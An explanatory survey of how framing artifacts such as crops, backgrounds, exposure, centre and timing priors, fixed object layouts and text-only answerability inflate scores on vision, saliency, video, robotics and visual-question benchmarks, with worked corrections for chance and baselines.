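Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard to remove this ambiguity. They collected images that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 versions, removed those with doubtful labels and kept 10,980. With standard preparation, CLIP scores 1.9% on this set and AlexNet scores 7.3%. CLIP scores lower because the images were chosen from its own failures, not because AlexNet is the better classifier. ResNet-50's near-zero score on ImageNet-A likewise results from how that dataset was filtered. The best network Taesiri and colleagues tested scored 39% on ImageNet-Hard, compared with 88.4% on ImageNet, but they estimate that 14.7% of ImageNet-Hard's labels are still wrong or debatable.

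### The ObjectNet dispute

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, tried to make a test without the usual regularities of photographs. They paid workers to photograph household objects at home, and a program assigned the room, the camera angle and the object's rotation at random. The 50,000 images show 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On those 113, classifiers trained on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

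Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three randomised properties. They report a gap of 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between camera angles. The room figure is weak evidence because they sorted the rooms from best to worst within each class before averaging, which produces a gap even if rooms make no difference. With about 40 photographs per class in each room, sampling noise alone would create a gap of more than 10 points.

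Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, proposed another cause. ImageNet pictures often show one object, while ObjectNet pictures show a room with several, and nothing in the picture indicates which one the label refers to. Borji drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 images of the shared classes and ran the classifiers on only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported. The gain was 20 to 30 points when Borji ran the same code on both full images and boxes, which is a fairer comparison because only the crop changes. One network's accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

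Borji calculates that, even on generous assumptions, accuracy on ObjectNet is still at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet. Both papers therefore show that ObjectNet is much harder, but they differ on how much of the original drop was a failure to recognise objects. The answer depends on which skill the benchmark is meant to test. Full images make the test unfairly hard if the skill is naming an object that someone has already pointed out. But if the skill is naming the main object in an ordinary kitchen, the box around the object does part of the task, as does extracting a suspicious function from a program in a security test.

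The box also gives information that a simple zoom doesn't. When Taesiri and colleagues combined predictions over zoomed-in crops of ObjectNet pictures, no network trained only on ImageNet gained or lost much more than 3 points. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as "highly centralized", but a box drawn by someone who knows the label also gives the object's exact position and size.

### Separating the object from its background

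A crop also determines how much background the classifier receives. Fish tend to appear with water and insects with leaves, so the background can be a shortcut to the label. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom et al., 2020) measured this effect on ImageNet pictures sorted into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect. It replaced the object in each picture with a tiled strip of its surroundings, so that only background remained.

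Networks trained on pictures without objects classified 40% to 50% of such pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This accuracy measures how much the background could reveal about the object. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures scored only 12% to 21% on the tiled backgrounds, so they used the background much less, at least when the object was missing. The editing also added a little signal, because the shape of the replaced area is a clue to the object's size.

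In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues kept each object but replaced its background with one from another image of the same class or from an image of a random class. Both versions involve cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a matching background. ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with matching backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Across the networks trained on ImageNet, the difference was 6 to 14 points and tended to be smaller for the more accurate networks.

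Two of their larger figures need more care. They say that a network trained on their nine-class set required the background for 35% of images, meaning that it classified those images correctly in the original but not after the object was moved to a random background. Some of these failures could come from a misleading new background or a rough edge around the object, rather than from the loss of the old background. They also found, for 87.5% of objects, at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. They got that figure by searching for the worst background, so it exaggerates the typical effect, just as the best of 324 crops does.

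Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, repeated the separation with 35 networks and ImageNet's full set of classes. They cut out the objects and used a program to paint in the missing background. Six representative networks still named the absent object correctly in 13.3% of the pictures on average, out of 1,000 possible labels. Some of that accuracy could come from the painting, which Xiao and colleagues had avoided because the program might add clues of its own, such as an insect in the gap on a flower. The networks were 12 to 16 points less accurate on objects against plain backgrounds than on the original photographs. When Bersch and colleagues pasted objects onto less and less related backgrounds, accuracy fell steadily, by 9 to 19 points from the closest match to the most distant, and CLIP showed the same decline.

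Removing the background thus lowers accuracy on ImageNet, while cropping it away raised accuracy in Borji's test on ObjectNet. These results are compatible because the benchmarks' backgrounds differ. ImageNet's tend to match the object, so models can use them as a shortcut. ObjectNet assigned the rooms at random, so its backgrounds carry little information about the object and mostly add distractions.

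### Camera settings

Exposure, the amount of light that reaches the sensor, is part of the framing too. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) examined the camera data stored with images in 13 widely used datasets. Only 3.3% of the 1.3 billion images had usable records of shutter speed, aperture and the sensor's sensitivity to light. Within that sample, a few common settings dominated, and between 50% and 80% of pictures were taken in automatic mode. Most benchmark photographs are therefore probably well exposed.

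Kotseruba and Tsotsos built the SNAP dataset by photographing 100 simple table-top scenes in bright and dim light, using every combination of a fixed set of camera settings, and discarding pictures that were almost entirely black or white. Of 23 classifiers, 21 scored 10 to 50 points lower on the remaining 37,558 images than on ImageNet. On the well-exposed images, however, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or beat their ImageNet scores. The overall drop therefore depends heavily on how many very dark and very bright pictures are included, and SNAP has far more of them than people would normally take or keep.

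The choice of exposures also determines whether people or models score higher. Kotseruba and Tsotsos asked 43 people and 13 open visual question-answering models to name or count objects in pictures at different exposures. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Over all exposures, the best model averaged 77% and people averaged 66%, mainly because people could make out almost nothing in the darkest pictures. At the best exposure, people reached 89% and the best model 80%.

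Different combinations of camera settings can let in the same amount of light and produce pictures that look nearly identical. Even the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers on nearly 10% of sets of such pictures. An ordinary benchmark has one photograph of each scene, so its score does not measure this inconsistency.

### Resolution and crops in multimodal models

The central crop still matters for ImageNet scores and for CLIP-type models, whose standard preprocessing also keeps a central square. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, Taesiri and colleagues found that zooming in improved the accuracy of networks trained only on ImageNet, but CLIP's accuracy fell as they zoomed in or out from the standard setting. They suggest that CLIP already picks out the relevant region internally and needs some background around it.

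Many chat models that accept images no longer crop them to a single central square. In the SNAP study, for example, Qwen2-VL divides an image into a number of patches that grows with its resolution, so it can keep the original proportions, while InternVL2 cuts a large image into tiles and adds a small copy of the whole. These methods keep the edges of the picture, but a limit on the number of patches or tiles can still shrink a large photograph until a small object is unreadable. Two scores from the same model may therefore differ because one tester allowed more pixels.

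Some models can also choose their own crops. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, could cut out and enlarge parts of an image while working on a question. The 324-crop study used the answer key to find the right region, but a model that crops for itself has to find that region on its own, so a benchmark can measure how well it searches. If the benchmark's makers have already cropped each picture to the object, the model doesn't have to search, and its score is weak evidence of how it would do with the whole photograph.

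## Tasks where the answer is a location

When the answer to a test item is a position, a model can guess it from the items' usual layout. A layout-only predictor answers with the typical position without examining the item. Its score is a lower bound on the shortcut floor, since a model may combine the layout with other hints. Written questions about position have a related weakness if one answer, such as "left", is correct more often than the others.

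### Predicting where people look

Saliency models predict which parts of a picture people will look at. Researchers get the correct answers by showing pictures to observers while an eye tracker records their fixations, the points where the eyes briefly rest. The model gives every pixel a value, which should be high where the fixations fall. *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations* (Judd, Durand and Torralba, 2012) compared ten models on 300 images viewed by 39 people. The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark succeeded that test in 2019.

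People look at the middle of most pictures more than at the edges, partly because photographers put their subjects there. The simplest baseline for predicting where people look is therefore a map that is highest in the middle, fades towards the edges and is the same for every picture. Hayes and Henderson took three widely cited saliency models, which predict where people look in a picture, and compared each with its own centre bias, the part of its output that does not depend on the picture. People viewed scenes to memorise them, judge their beauty or search them. The centre biases alone explained more of where people looked than the full models did.

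Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, measured the effect in bits per fixation. A model that scores one bit more than another assigns, on average, twice the probability to the places where people looked. A model that assigns equal probability to every part of the picture scores zero. On 463 photographs, predicting each observer's fixations from those of the other observers gave 2.1 bits, which they treat as the ceiling. A map built only from fixations on other photographs gave 0.89 bits, or 42% of the ceiling. Many published models scored below 0.89 bits before Kümmerer and colleagues added a centre bias to them.

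The best model, a set of neural networks called eDN, reached 1.29 bits. That is 62% of the ceiling, but only 34% of the distance between the centre baseline and the ceiling. The second figure is calculated in the same way as the correction for the shortcut floor: (0.62 − 0.42)/(1 − 0.42).

### A hidden centre bias

In salient-object detection, a program has to outline the object that stands out most in a picture. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen (2015), in *On the Distribution of Salient Objects in Web Images*, analysed a standard set of 1,000 such pictures. The objects' average position differed from the exact centre by at most 0.3% of the picture's width and height. A map that always marks the centre, whatever the picture shows, had its peak on the object in about 70% of the pictures, compared with 71% for one published method that did analyse the picture.

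Region contrast, a leading method, had a centre bias that its makers had not discussed. It rates each region by how much its colours differ from those of other regions, and gives nearby regions more weight. Regions in the middle are closer to the other regions, so their weights add up to more. When Schauerte and Stiefelhagen rescaled the weights to add up to 1 for every region, the share of pictures in which the map's peak fell on the object dropped from 91.4% to 86.8%. Adding an explicit central blob to the corrected method raised the share to 92.4%.

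An earlier comparison concluded that adding a central blob makes little difference to such methods. Schauerte and Stiefelhagen reply that a second blob would make little difference to a method that already has one. They used a dataset limited to pictures with a distinct object, so the effect may be smaller on other datasets. They recommend the corrected method without the blob for surveillance cameras and robots, which have no photographer to centre the subject.

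### Shuffled AUC and information gain

A common score for saliency maps is the AUC, or area under the curve. It can be computed by pairing fixations with control points and comparing the map's value s at each:

AUC = P(s(fixation) > s(control)) + ½ P(s(fixation) = s(control))

A map with no information about the fixations has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Plain AUC uses control points spread evenly over the picture. Shuffled AUC takes them from fixations on other pictures, so they have the same centre bias as the fixations being predicted.

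Suppose every picture has five zones of equal size, a centre and four corners. Across the collection, half the fixations land in the centre and an eighth in each corner. A central blob has a higher value in the centre than in the corners, which all have the same value. With evenly spread controls, the fixation is central and the control is not in 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of pairs, and the values tie in another 50%. Ties count as half, so the blob's AUC is 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. With shuffled controls, the fixation has the higher value in only 25% of pairs and the values tie in 50%, so the AUC is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, the same as for a map with no information.

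The choice of controls also affects how real models compare. On the CAT2000 dataset in the MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, the 2013 model CovSal and the neural network SALICON have almost the same plain AUC (0.840 and 0.841), but their shuffled AUCs are 0.557 and 0.647.

Information gain uses probabilities instead of rankings. For N fixations, where xᵢ is the position of a fixation and Iᵢ the picture, *DeepGaze IIE* (2021), which presents a model for predicting gaze, defines it as

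IG = (1/N) Σ [log₂ p_model(xᵢ | Iᵢ) − log₂ p_baseline(xᵢ)]

The baseline is a centre-only model, which scores exactly zero. In the five-zone example, it gives the centre a probability of 1/2 and each corner 1/8. Suppose one picture has a dog in a corner, and a model gives that corner 1/2, the centre 1/4 and each other corner 1/12. Of eight fixations, four land on the dog, two in the centre and two in the other corners. Each fixation on the dog adds log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/8) = 2 bits to the model's score. Each one in the centre subtracts 1 bit, and each one in the other corners subtracts 0.58. The total is about 4.8 bits, or 0.60 per fixation.

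### Finding a moment in a video

In video moment retrieval, a program receives a video and a sentence and has to mark when the described event starts and ends. An answer usually counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true moment passes a threshold such as 0.5. IoU is the time the two intervals share, divided by the total time they cover together.

Otani, Nakashima and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Hidden Challenges in Query-Based Video Moment Retrieval*, found strong patterns in when the target moments occur in two standard datasets. In Charades-STA, for which paid workers filmed themselves acting out short scripts, the moments tend to begin at the start and last about a fifth of the video. ActivityNet Captions, a set of YouTube videos, has a cluster of moments that begin at the start and last about a tenth of the video. The verb in the query narrows the likely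 locations further, since people in Charades-STA tend to open things at the beginning of the video and leave at the end.

Otani and colleagues then built predictors that don't use the video. One samples from the typical start times and durations for the first verb in the sentence, and it beat several published neural networks on Charades-STA. On ActivityNet Captions, it did worse than the networks, but a network trained on the sentences alone came close to the best published result. Completely random intervals scored 10.8% on Charades-STA and 13.6% on ActivityNet Captions.

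Even a network that receives the video may not use it. Otani and colleagues cut the test videos into short segments and shuffled them, which should disrupt any answer that depends on when events happen. The score of 2D-TAN, a leading network, hardly changed on Charades-STA or ActivityNet Captions, and 67.9% of its answers on the latter stayed exactly the same. Another network, SCDM, lost much of its accuracy on Charades-STA but not on ActivityNet Captions.

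People do badly on the same tests. Otani and colleagues had five people re-mark each moment in a sample of videos. On Charades-STA, a randomly chosen annotator matched the official answer 42.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for SCDM. The annotators had not seen the typical times in the training data, and many sentences fitted more than one moment. When a match with any of the new annotations counted as correct, people scored 83.3%, SCDM 59.5% and the verb-based predictor 36.5%.

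In *A Closer Look at Debiased Temporal Sentence Grounding in Videos*, Lan, Yuan and colleagues (2022) re-split both datasets so that typical times would no longer help. They estimated how common each combination of start and end time was, and set aside roughly the rarest fifth as a test set of unusual moments. They kept all moments from the same video in the same split. A second test set kept the usual distribution of times.

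They also changed the score, because a very long guess can pass a low IoU threshold. An answer that passes now earns (1 − |error in start|) × (1 − |error in end|), with both errors measured as fractions of the video's length. If the true moment is the last 60% of a video, answering with the whole video has an IoU of 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, that answer used to earn a full point and now earns 0.6. The table uses this score with a threshold of 0.7.

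| Predictor | Charades, usual times | Charades, unusual times | ActivityNet, usual times | ActivityNet, unusual times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical start and end times only | 9.3% | 2.2% | 12.3% | 0.1% |
| CTRL | 11.9% | 12.0% | 4.3% | 2.5% |
| 2D-TAN | 28.8% | 13.7% | 29.0% | 9.8% |
| SCDM | 30.8% | 22.2% | 22.0% | 9.3% |
| WSSL | 4.3% | 8.3% | 6.2% | 1.8% |

CTRL compares the sentence with each candidate clip separately, without information about where the clip is in the video. That may explain why its accuracy doesn't drop on the unusual moments in Charades, though it is less accurate than the stronger networks on both tests.

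Subtracting the simple time prior explains only part of 2D-TAN's drop. Under the ordinary score, 2D-TAN located 31.3% of the usual ActivityNet moments, and the predictor that used only typical times located 13.6%. The shortcut-floor formula lowers 2D-TAN's score to about 20%, but it located only 10.4% of the unusual moments. 2D-TAN may have learned finer patterns, such as the typical times for each verb. Lan and colleagues also excluded moments longer than half the video from the unusual test, which may make it harder because short moments leave less room for error.

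WSSL's score shows a weakness in the new test. Lan and colleagues found that WSSL's answers had converged on a few intervals, such as the first half, second half or whole of the video. It still scored 8.3% on the unusual Charades moments, almost four times as much as the predictor based on typical training times. A layout-only baseline for a re-divided test therefore has to include fixed guesses that suit the new distribution as well as the old one.

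Typical times remain a problem in this field. *Adaptive Evidential Learning for Temporal-Semantic Robustness in Moment Retrieval* (2025) reports the bias in most of its datasets. On the re-divided Charades, its method has a gap of 3.3 points between usual and unusual moments, compared with 12 for an older method. *Diversified Augmentation with Domain Adaptation for Debiased Video Temporal Grounding* (2025) made the times in the training data more varied, which raised the Moment-DETR network's accuracy on the unusual Charades moments from 46.7% to 54.9% at a threshold of 0.5.

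### Robot arms and fixed object positions

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many developers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle in a basket. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' starting positions that are too small to notice. A model can therefore succeed by moving the arm to where the object usually is.

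Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further and tested three models that succeed more than 70% of the time on the original tasks. On the LIBERO-Goal tasks, success rates fell to zero for OpenVLA and pi0 and to 38% for the newer pi0.5. When they tested increasing distances, OpenVLA and pi0 failed completely once the object had moved more than 0.2 simulator units, and pi0.5 failed beyond about 0.4.

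A model that fails when an object is moved may have memorised the old position, or the new position may simply be harder to reach. The model's errors are better evidence of memorisation. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot arm still closed on the empty spot where the bottle normally stood. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. These are individual demonstrations, so they do not show how often such errors occur.

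Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models and found smaller losses. The table gives success rates for six of them.

| Model | Original tasks | Changed layout |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 77.1% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 76.5% |
| pi0 | 94.2% | 70.4% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 39.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 34.3% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 31.6% |

These averages understate the effect of moving the target, because some of the changed layouts only add other objects to the scene. When Fei and colleagues separated the two changes, the extra objects made little difference to five of the models, including pi0 and UniVLA, while moving the target sharply lowered success. The two benchmarks also move objects by different amounts, so success could fall to zero in one and to 70% in the other without the results conflicting.

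Zhou and colleagues attribute the high original scores to rote memorisation, but another experiment by Fei and colleagues complicates that explanation. When they replaced all the camera images with black frames, success fell almost to zero, so the models were not replaying one fixed movement regardless of the images. The models may have used the images to recognise a familiar scene and then made the movement that went with it. A script that replays a recorded demonstration without any camera would directly measure how much the fixed layout raises the scores.

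More varied training helps somewhat. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes, and its success rate on changed layouts rose from 68.7% to 77.6%. The same automated process produced both the training and test scenes, so the gain might be smaller on a test made differently.

By October 2026, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8% success across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. Those changes also cover lighting, camera angle and wording. The paper still names large rearrangements of the scene as an unsolved problem. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), published a month later, compares each model's performance with its own performance on unaltered tasks. By that measure, UniVLA is more fragile than WorldVLA when the layout changes, because it keeps 36% of its original success rate while WorldVLA keeps 50%, although UniVLA's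 original rate is far higher.

### Clicking on screen elements

Software agents that operate a computer must turn an instruction into a click at the right point on the screen. Layout could help here too, since a window's close button, for instance, is usually in a top corner. In *BAMI*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why models fail on ScreenSpot-Pro, a difficult test of this skill. They traced the errors mainly to high image resolution, which makes clicks imprecise, and to interface elements that are easy to confuse. Narrowing the search in stages, then choosing among candidates, raised one model's accuracy from 51.9% to 57.8%.

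An analysis of errors cannot show whether some of the correct clicks came from knowing the usual layout. A tester could measure this by giving a model the instruction without the screenshot and counting how often its click lands on the target. Researchers do not appear to have published such a score for these tests, so the size of any inflation is unknown. It is probably small for tiny icons on a large screen, where a rough guess would nearly always miss.

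### When the prior is part of the right answer

Human gaze really does favour the centre, so a model that left out this preference would predict the wrong places. Photographers are only one cause. Tseng, Carmi and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying center bias of observers in free viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, recorded 17 people watching video clips and found that viewing strategy also played a part, especially just after a new scene appeared. *Stimulus Center Bias Persists Irrespective of Its Position on the Display* reports that the preference follows the picture rather than the screen.

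Shuffled AUC handles this badly, because it can give a model a higher score for leaving the centre out. The table illustrates this with the picture of the dog, comparing the central blob, the model described earlier, and the same model after dividing its probability in each zone by the baseline's. Kümmerer and colleagues define image-based saliency by this ratio, p(x, y | I)/p(x, y), and note that it gives the best possible shuffled AUC. The last column shows these ratios rescaled to add up to 1.

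| Prediction for the dog picture | Plain AUC | Shuffled AUC | Information gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central blob | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Full model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Full model divided by the baseline | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

The full model matches the fixations exactly, but shuffled AUC ranks it below the version without the centre preference. The blob scores below 0.5 because people looked at the middle of this picture less than usual. Information gain ranks the full model first. The centre preference alone adds no information gain because the baseline already contains it, but a model without that preference loses bits whenever someone looks at the middle.

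Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, remove the conflict by separating a model from its maps. The model outputs its probabilities once, and the tester uses them to derive the best map for each score. In the example, the full model would then get 0.70 on both versions of AUC.

The raw score is still the right one for some purposes. Someone who wants to predict where people will look on a photograph benefits from all of eDN's 1.29 bits, whatever their source. The 0.40 bits above the baseline measure what the model adds by analysing the picture. A robot that will always find its bottle in the same place can rely on that position, so its success rate on the original LIBERO tasks may be a fair forecast of its performance. That rate is not a fair forecast for a kitchen where people move things.

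## Image questions that can be answered without the image

Many benchmarks include written questions about images. A model may be able to answer these questions without the image, either because it has learned the usual answer or because the test favours some answers over others. Testers check for this by removing the image and keeping everything else the same. The model's score without the image is its blind score, and the vision-blind gap is its score with the image minus its blind score.

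### Prior knowledge and skewed answers

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of shortcut. Knowledge-based shortcuts come from pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text. A model can estimate the height of a fridge it has never seen because it has learned how tall fridges usually are. Statistical shortcuts come from regularities in the test itself. In VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding with videos of rooms, the answer to over half of the counting questions is "2", so a program that always answers "2" would get most of them right. CV-Bench asks which of two objects in a photograph is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one.

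The two kinds can overlap. Bookcases usually stand against walls, so a model might guess from general knowledge that the bookcase is farther away. But a rate of 42 out of 42 also depends on which photographs and pairs of objects the makers chose.

Both benchmarks generate their questions from templates, which makes such patterns easy to learn. When size questions differ mainly in the object's name, a program can link each name to a typical answer. Brown and colleagues trained a simple program to estimate object sizes in VSI-Bench from the text, and it relied almost entirely on the average size for that type of object. Dishwashers, for example, barely vary in size. VSI-Bench gives partial credit for close estimates, so a typical size can earn a good score even when it is slightly wrong.

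A model can use its general knowledge immediately, but it usually needs examples to learn a test's own patterns. Without the images, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 52.3% on the multiple-choice questions of MMMU, which tests college-level knowledge, and 44.8% on CV-Bench, barely above the chance level of 41.8%. Both scores may be slightly low because refusals counted as wrong. Brown and colleagues trained a text-only model on part of each test's own questions. Its score rose a lot on CV-Bench and VSI-Bench but little on MMMU.

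Training a model on questions similar to a benchmark's can raise its score without improving the intended skill much. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them. The gap between the two scores grew by only 1.6 points. The trained model may still use the videos when it has them, but most of its 20-point improvement is poor evidence of better spatial understanding.

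Researchers noticed the problem long before today's chat models. Brown and colleagues recount that the 2015 benchmark VQA (visual question answering) was introduced with results for models that received only the question. In 2016, models given only the questions and candidate answers of another benchmark, Visual7W, were competitive with models that also received the images. In response, the 2017 benchmark VQA v2 paired each question with similar images that had different answers.

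### How much of a score remains without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro on six benchmarks with and without the images. Three of the benchmarks were medical and three were general, including two based on video. The prompts did not mention that anything was missing. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores on average. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories when told to guess.

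Asadi and colleagues asked the models 200 other questions about images without supplying the images, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. An explanation that mentions details of a picture is therefore weak evidence that a model used the picture.

Asadi and colleagues conclude that the non-visual part of each score was larger than the visual part, because the score without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. This comparison is misleading unless it accounts for chance. Their version of VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, consists of 430 yes/no questions, so random guessing gives an expected score of 50%, and even a perfect score would add only another 50 points. The non-visual part will therefore be at least as large as the visual part for any model that guesses at random without the image. A model that scores 80% with images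 and 50% without them keeps 62.5% of its score, even if the question text contains no clues to the answers.

A better measure is the share of the above-chance score that remains without images:

(B − g) / (A − g)

where A is the score with images, B is the blind score and g is the chance level. In the yes/no example, this share is zero. The table applies the formula to three models on three multiple-choice benchmarks, using the counts of correct blind answers that Asadi and colleagues report. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU with four options per question, so chance is 25%. MedXpertQA-MM, which covers medicine, and MicroVQA, which covers microscopy, have up to five options, and the table assumes a chance level of 20%.

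| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Share of score kept | Share kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
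| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

Over these nine cases, text alone accounts for an average of 63% of the raw score and 47% of the score above chance. This is a serious weakness in benchmarks of visual understanding, but it does not support the claim that most of every score is non-visual. Two of the rows contradict that claim even without the correction for chance. On both MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro gains more from the images than it scores without them, perhaps because these counts come from a different run.

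The blind scores have explanations other than framing artifacts. Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and their standard prompts for all three medical benchmarks included the name. The newer models' greater knowledge probably contributes too. MMMU-Pro leaves out the MMMU questions that earlier text-only models could answer, yet these newer models still answered 45% to 50% of the rest without images.

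A model's score without images also does not show how it answers the same questions with them. Gemini-3-Pro answered 81% of the MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images, and at least 36 of those points came from questions it got wrong without them. For the rest of its correct answers, it may have used the image, the text or both.

### The text-only X-ray model

The most striking result in *Mirage* concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) built it by having GPT-4o turn each of a set of radiologists' written reports into bullet points and then into questions, without showing it the X-rays. Radiologists helped refine the prompts and checked samples of the questions.

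Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot process images, on 100,000 of ReXVQA's public training questions with the images removed. The model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training is unlikely to have included the benchmark. On questions it had not been trained on, it beat all the frontier models they compared it with, some of which have hundreds of billions of parameters. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

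Asadi and colleagues report that the text-only model also surpassed radiologists "by more than 10% on average". The human scores probably come from a study by Pal and colleagues, in which three radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty) answered questions on 200 cases. They scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%, an average of 70.9%. The text-only model therefore scored above about 81% if "10%" means percentage points, or above about 78% if it means a tenth of the residents' average. Either score would beat the best resident, though the residents answered only a small sample of the questions.

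The first reading is more likely. *Mirage* reports in its abstract that the text-only model ranked first on the benchmark, and Pal and colleagues report that MedGemma, a medical model with access to the images, scored 83.2%. If the text-only model outranked MedGemma on the same questions, it beat the residents' average by at least 12 points.

Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the Stanford paper "damning" and took the X-ray result as a sign that something is deeply wrong. The result proves that ReXVQA's questions and answer options contain enough information for a top score without any X-rays. A high score therefore cannot by itself show that a model can read X-rays, and beating the residents on this benchmark cannot show that a model reads them better than the residents do.

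The result doesn't prove that the other models reached their scores in the same way. The text-only model had 100,000 examples from which to learn the benchmark's patterns, and a general-purpose model may have had none. The shortcuts don't help every model, since LLaVA scored 26.6% with the images, barely above chance.

Running the other models without images is a more direct test. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models on 500 ReXVQA questions, without first training them on the benchmark. The models averaged 61% without the X-rays and 74% with them. The text therefore probably contributes heavily to ordinary models' scores on ReXVQA as well, although the X-rays do help.

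### Newer models and other benchmarks

Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, all newer than the models in *Mirage*. The table gives average accuracy on eight of their ten sets of questions.

| Benchmark | Subject | Without image | With image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medicine | 41% | 43% |
| MicroVQA | Microscopy | 57% | 60% |
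| ReXVQA | Chest X-rays | 61% | 74% |
| PathVQA | Pathology | 28% | 46% |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 31% | 67% |
| InfoVQA | Infographics | 34% | 88% |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |

The vision-blind gap ranges from about 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM to 77 on DocVQA. A model can seldom guess the total on an unseen invoice, but it can often work out a likely diagnosis from a written description of the patient. The small gap on MedXpertQA-MM probably exaggerates the problem. Ahmed and colleagues limited the length of most models' answers, which cut some answers short, and accuracy with images was only 43%, compared with 66% to 78% for the models in *Mirage*.

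These averages are also weak evidence about GPT-5.5 because they exclude its empty answers, which made up 79% of its answers to questions asked without images. The MMMU-Pro results are unusable because accuracy was only 10% even with images, far below chance.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested a rule from *Mirage* that treats a question as compromised if any of the models answers it correctly without the image. If five models guess independently on a yes/no question, the probability that at least one is right is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%. The rule flagged 86.2% of their yes/no questions. It flagged 61.0% of their multiple-choice questions, compared with the 69.9% expected from guessing. The observed rates are lower than the guessing rates probably because the models sometimes declined to answer and tended to make the same mistakes. Neither observed rate shows that the text revealed the answers. The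 rule also flagged 17.5% of the other open-ended questions, which is better evidence because a random guess is very unlikely to be right.

Correcting for chance does not always reduce the problem much. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Accuracy averaged 62.6% with the full question and 54.0% without the image, and chance was about 22%. Without the image, the models kept 79% of their above-chance accuracy. Some of that may be legitimate medical reasoning, since a doctor would also use the patient's history, but it is not evidence of skill with images. Wang and colleagues stress that the models may still use the images. When the models were given only the answer options, adding the image raised accuracy by 14 points.

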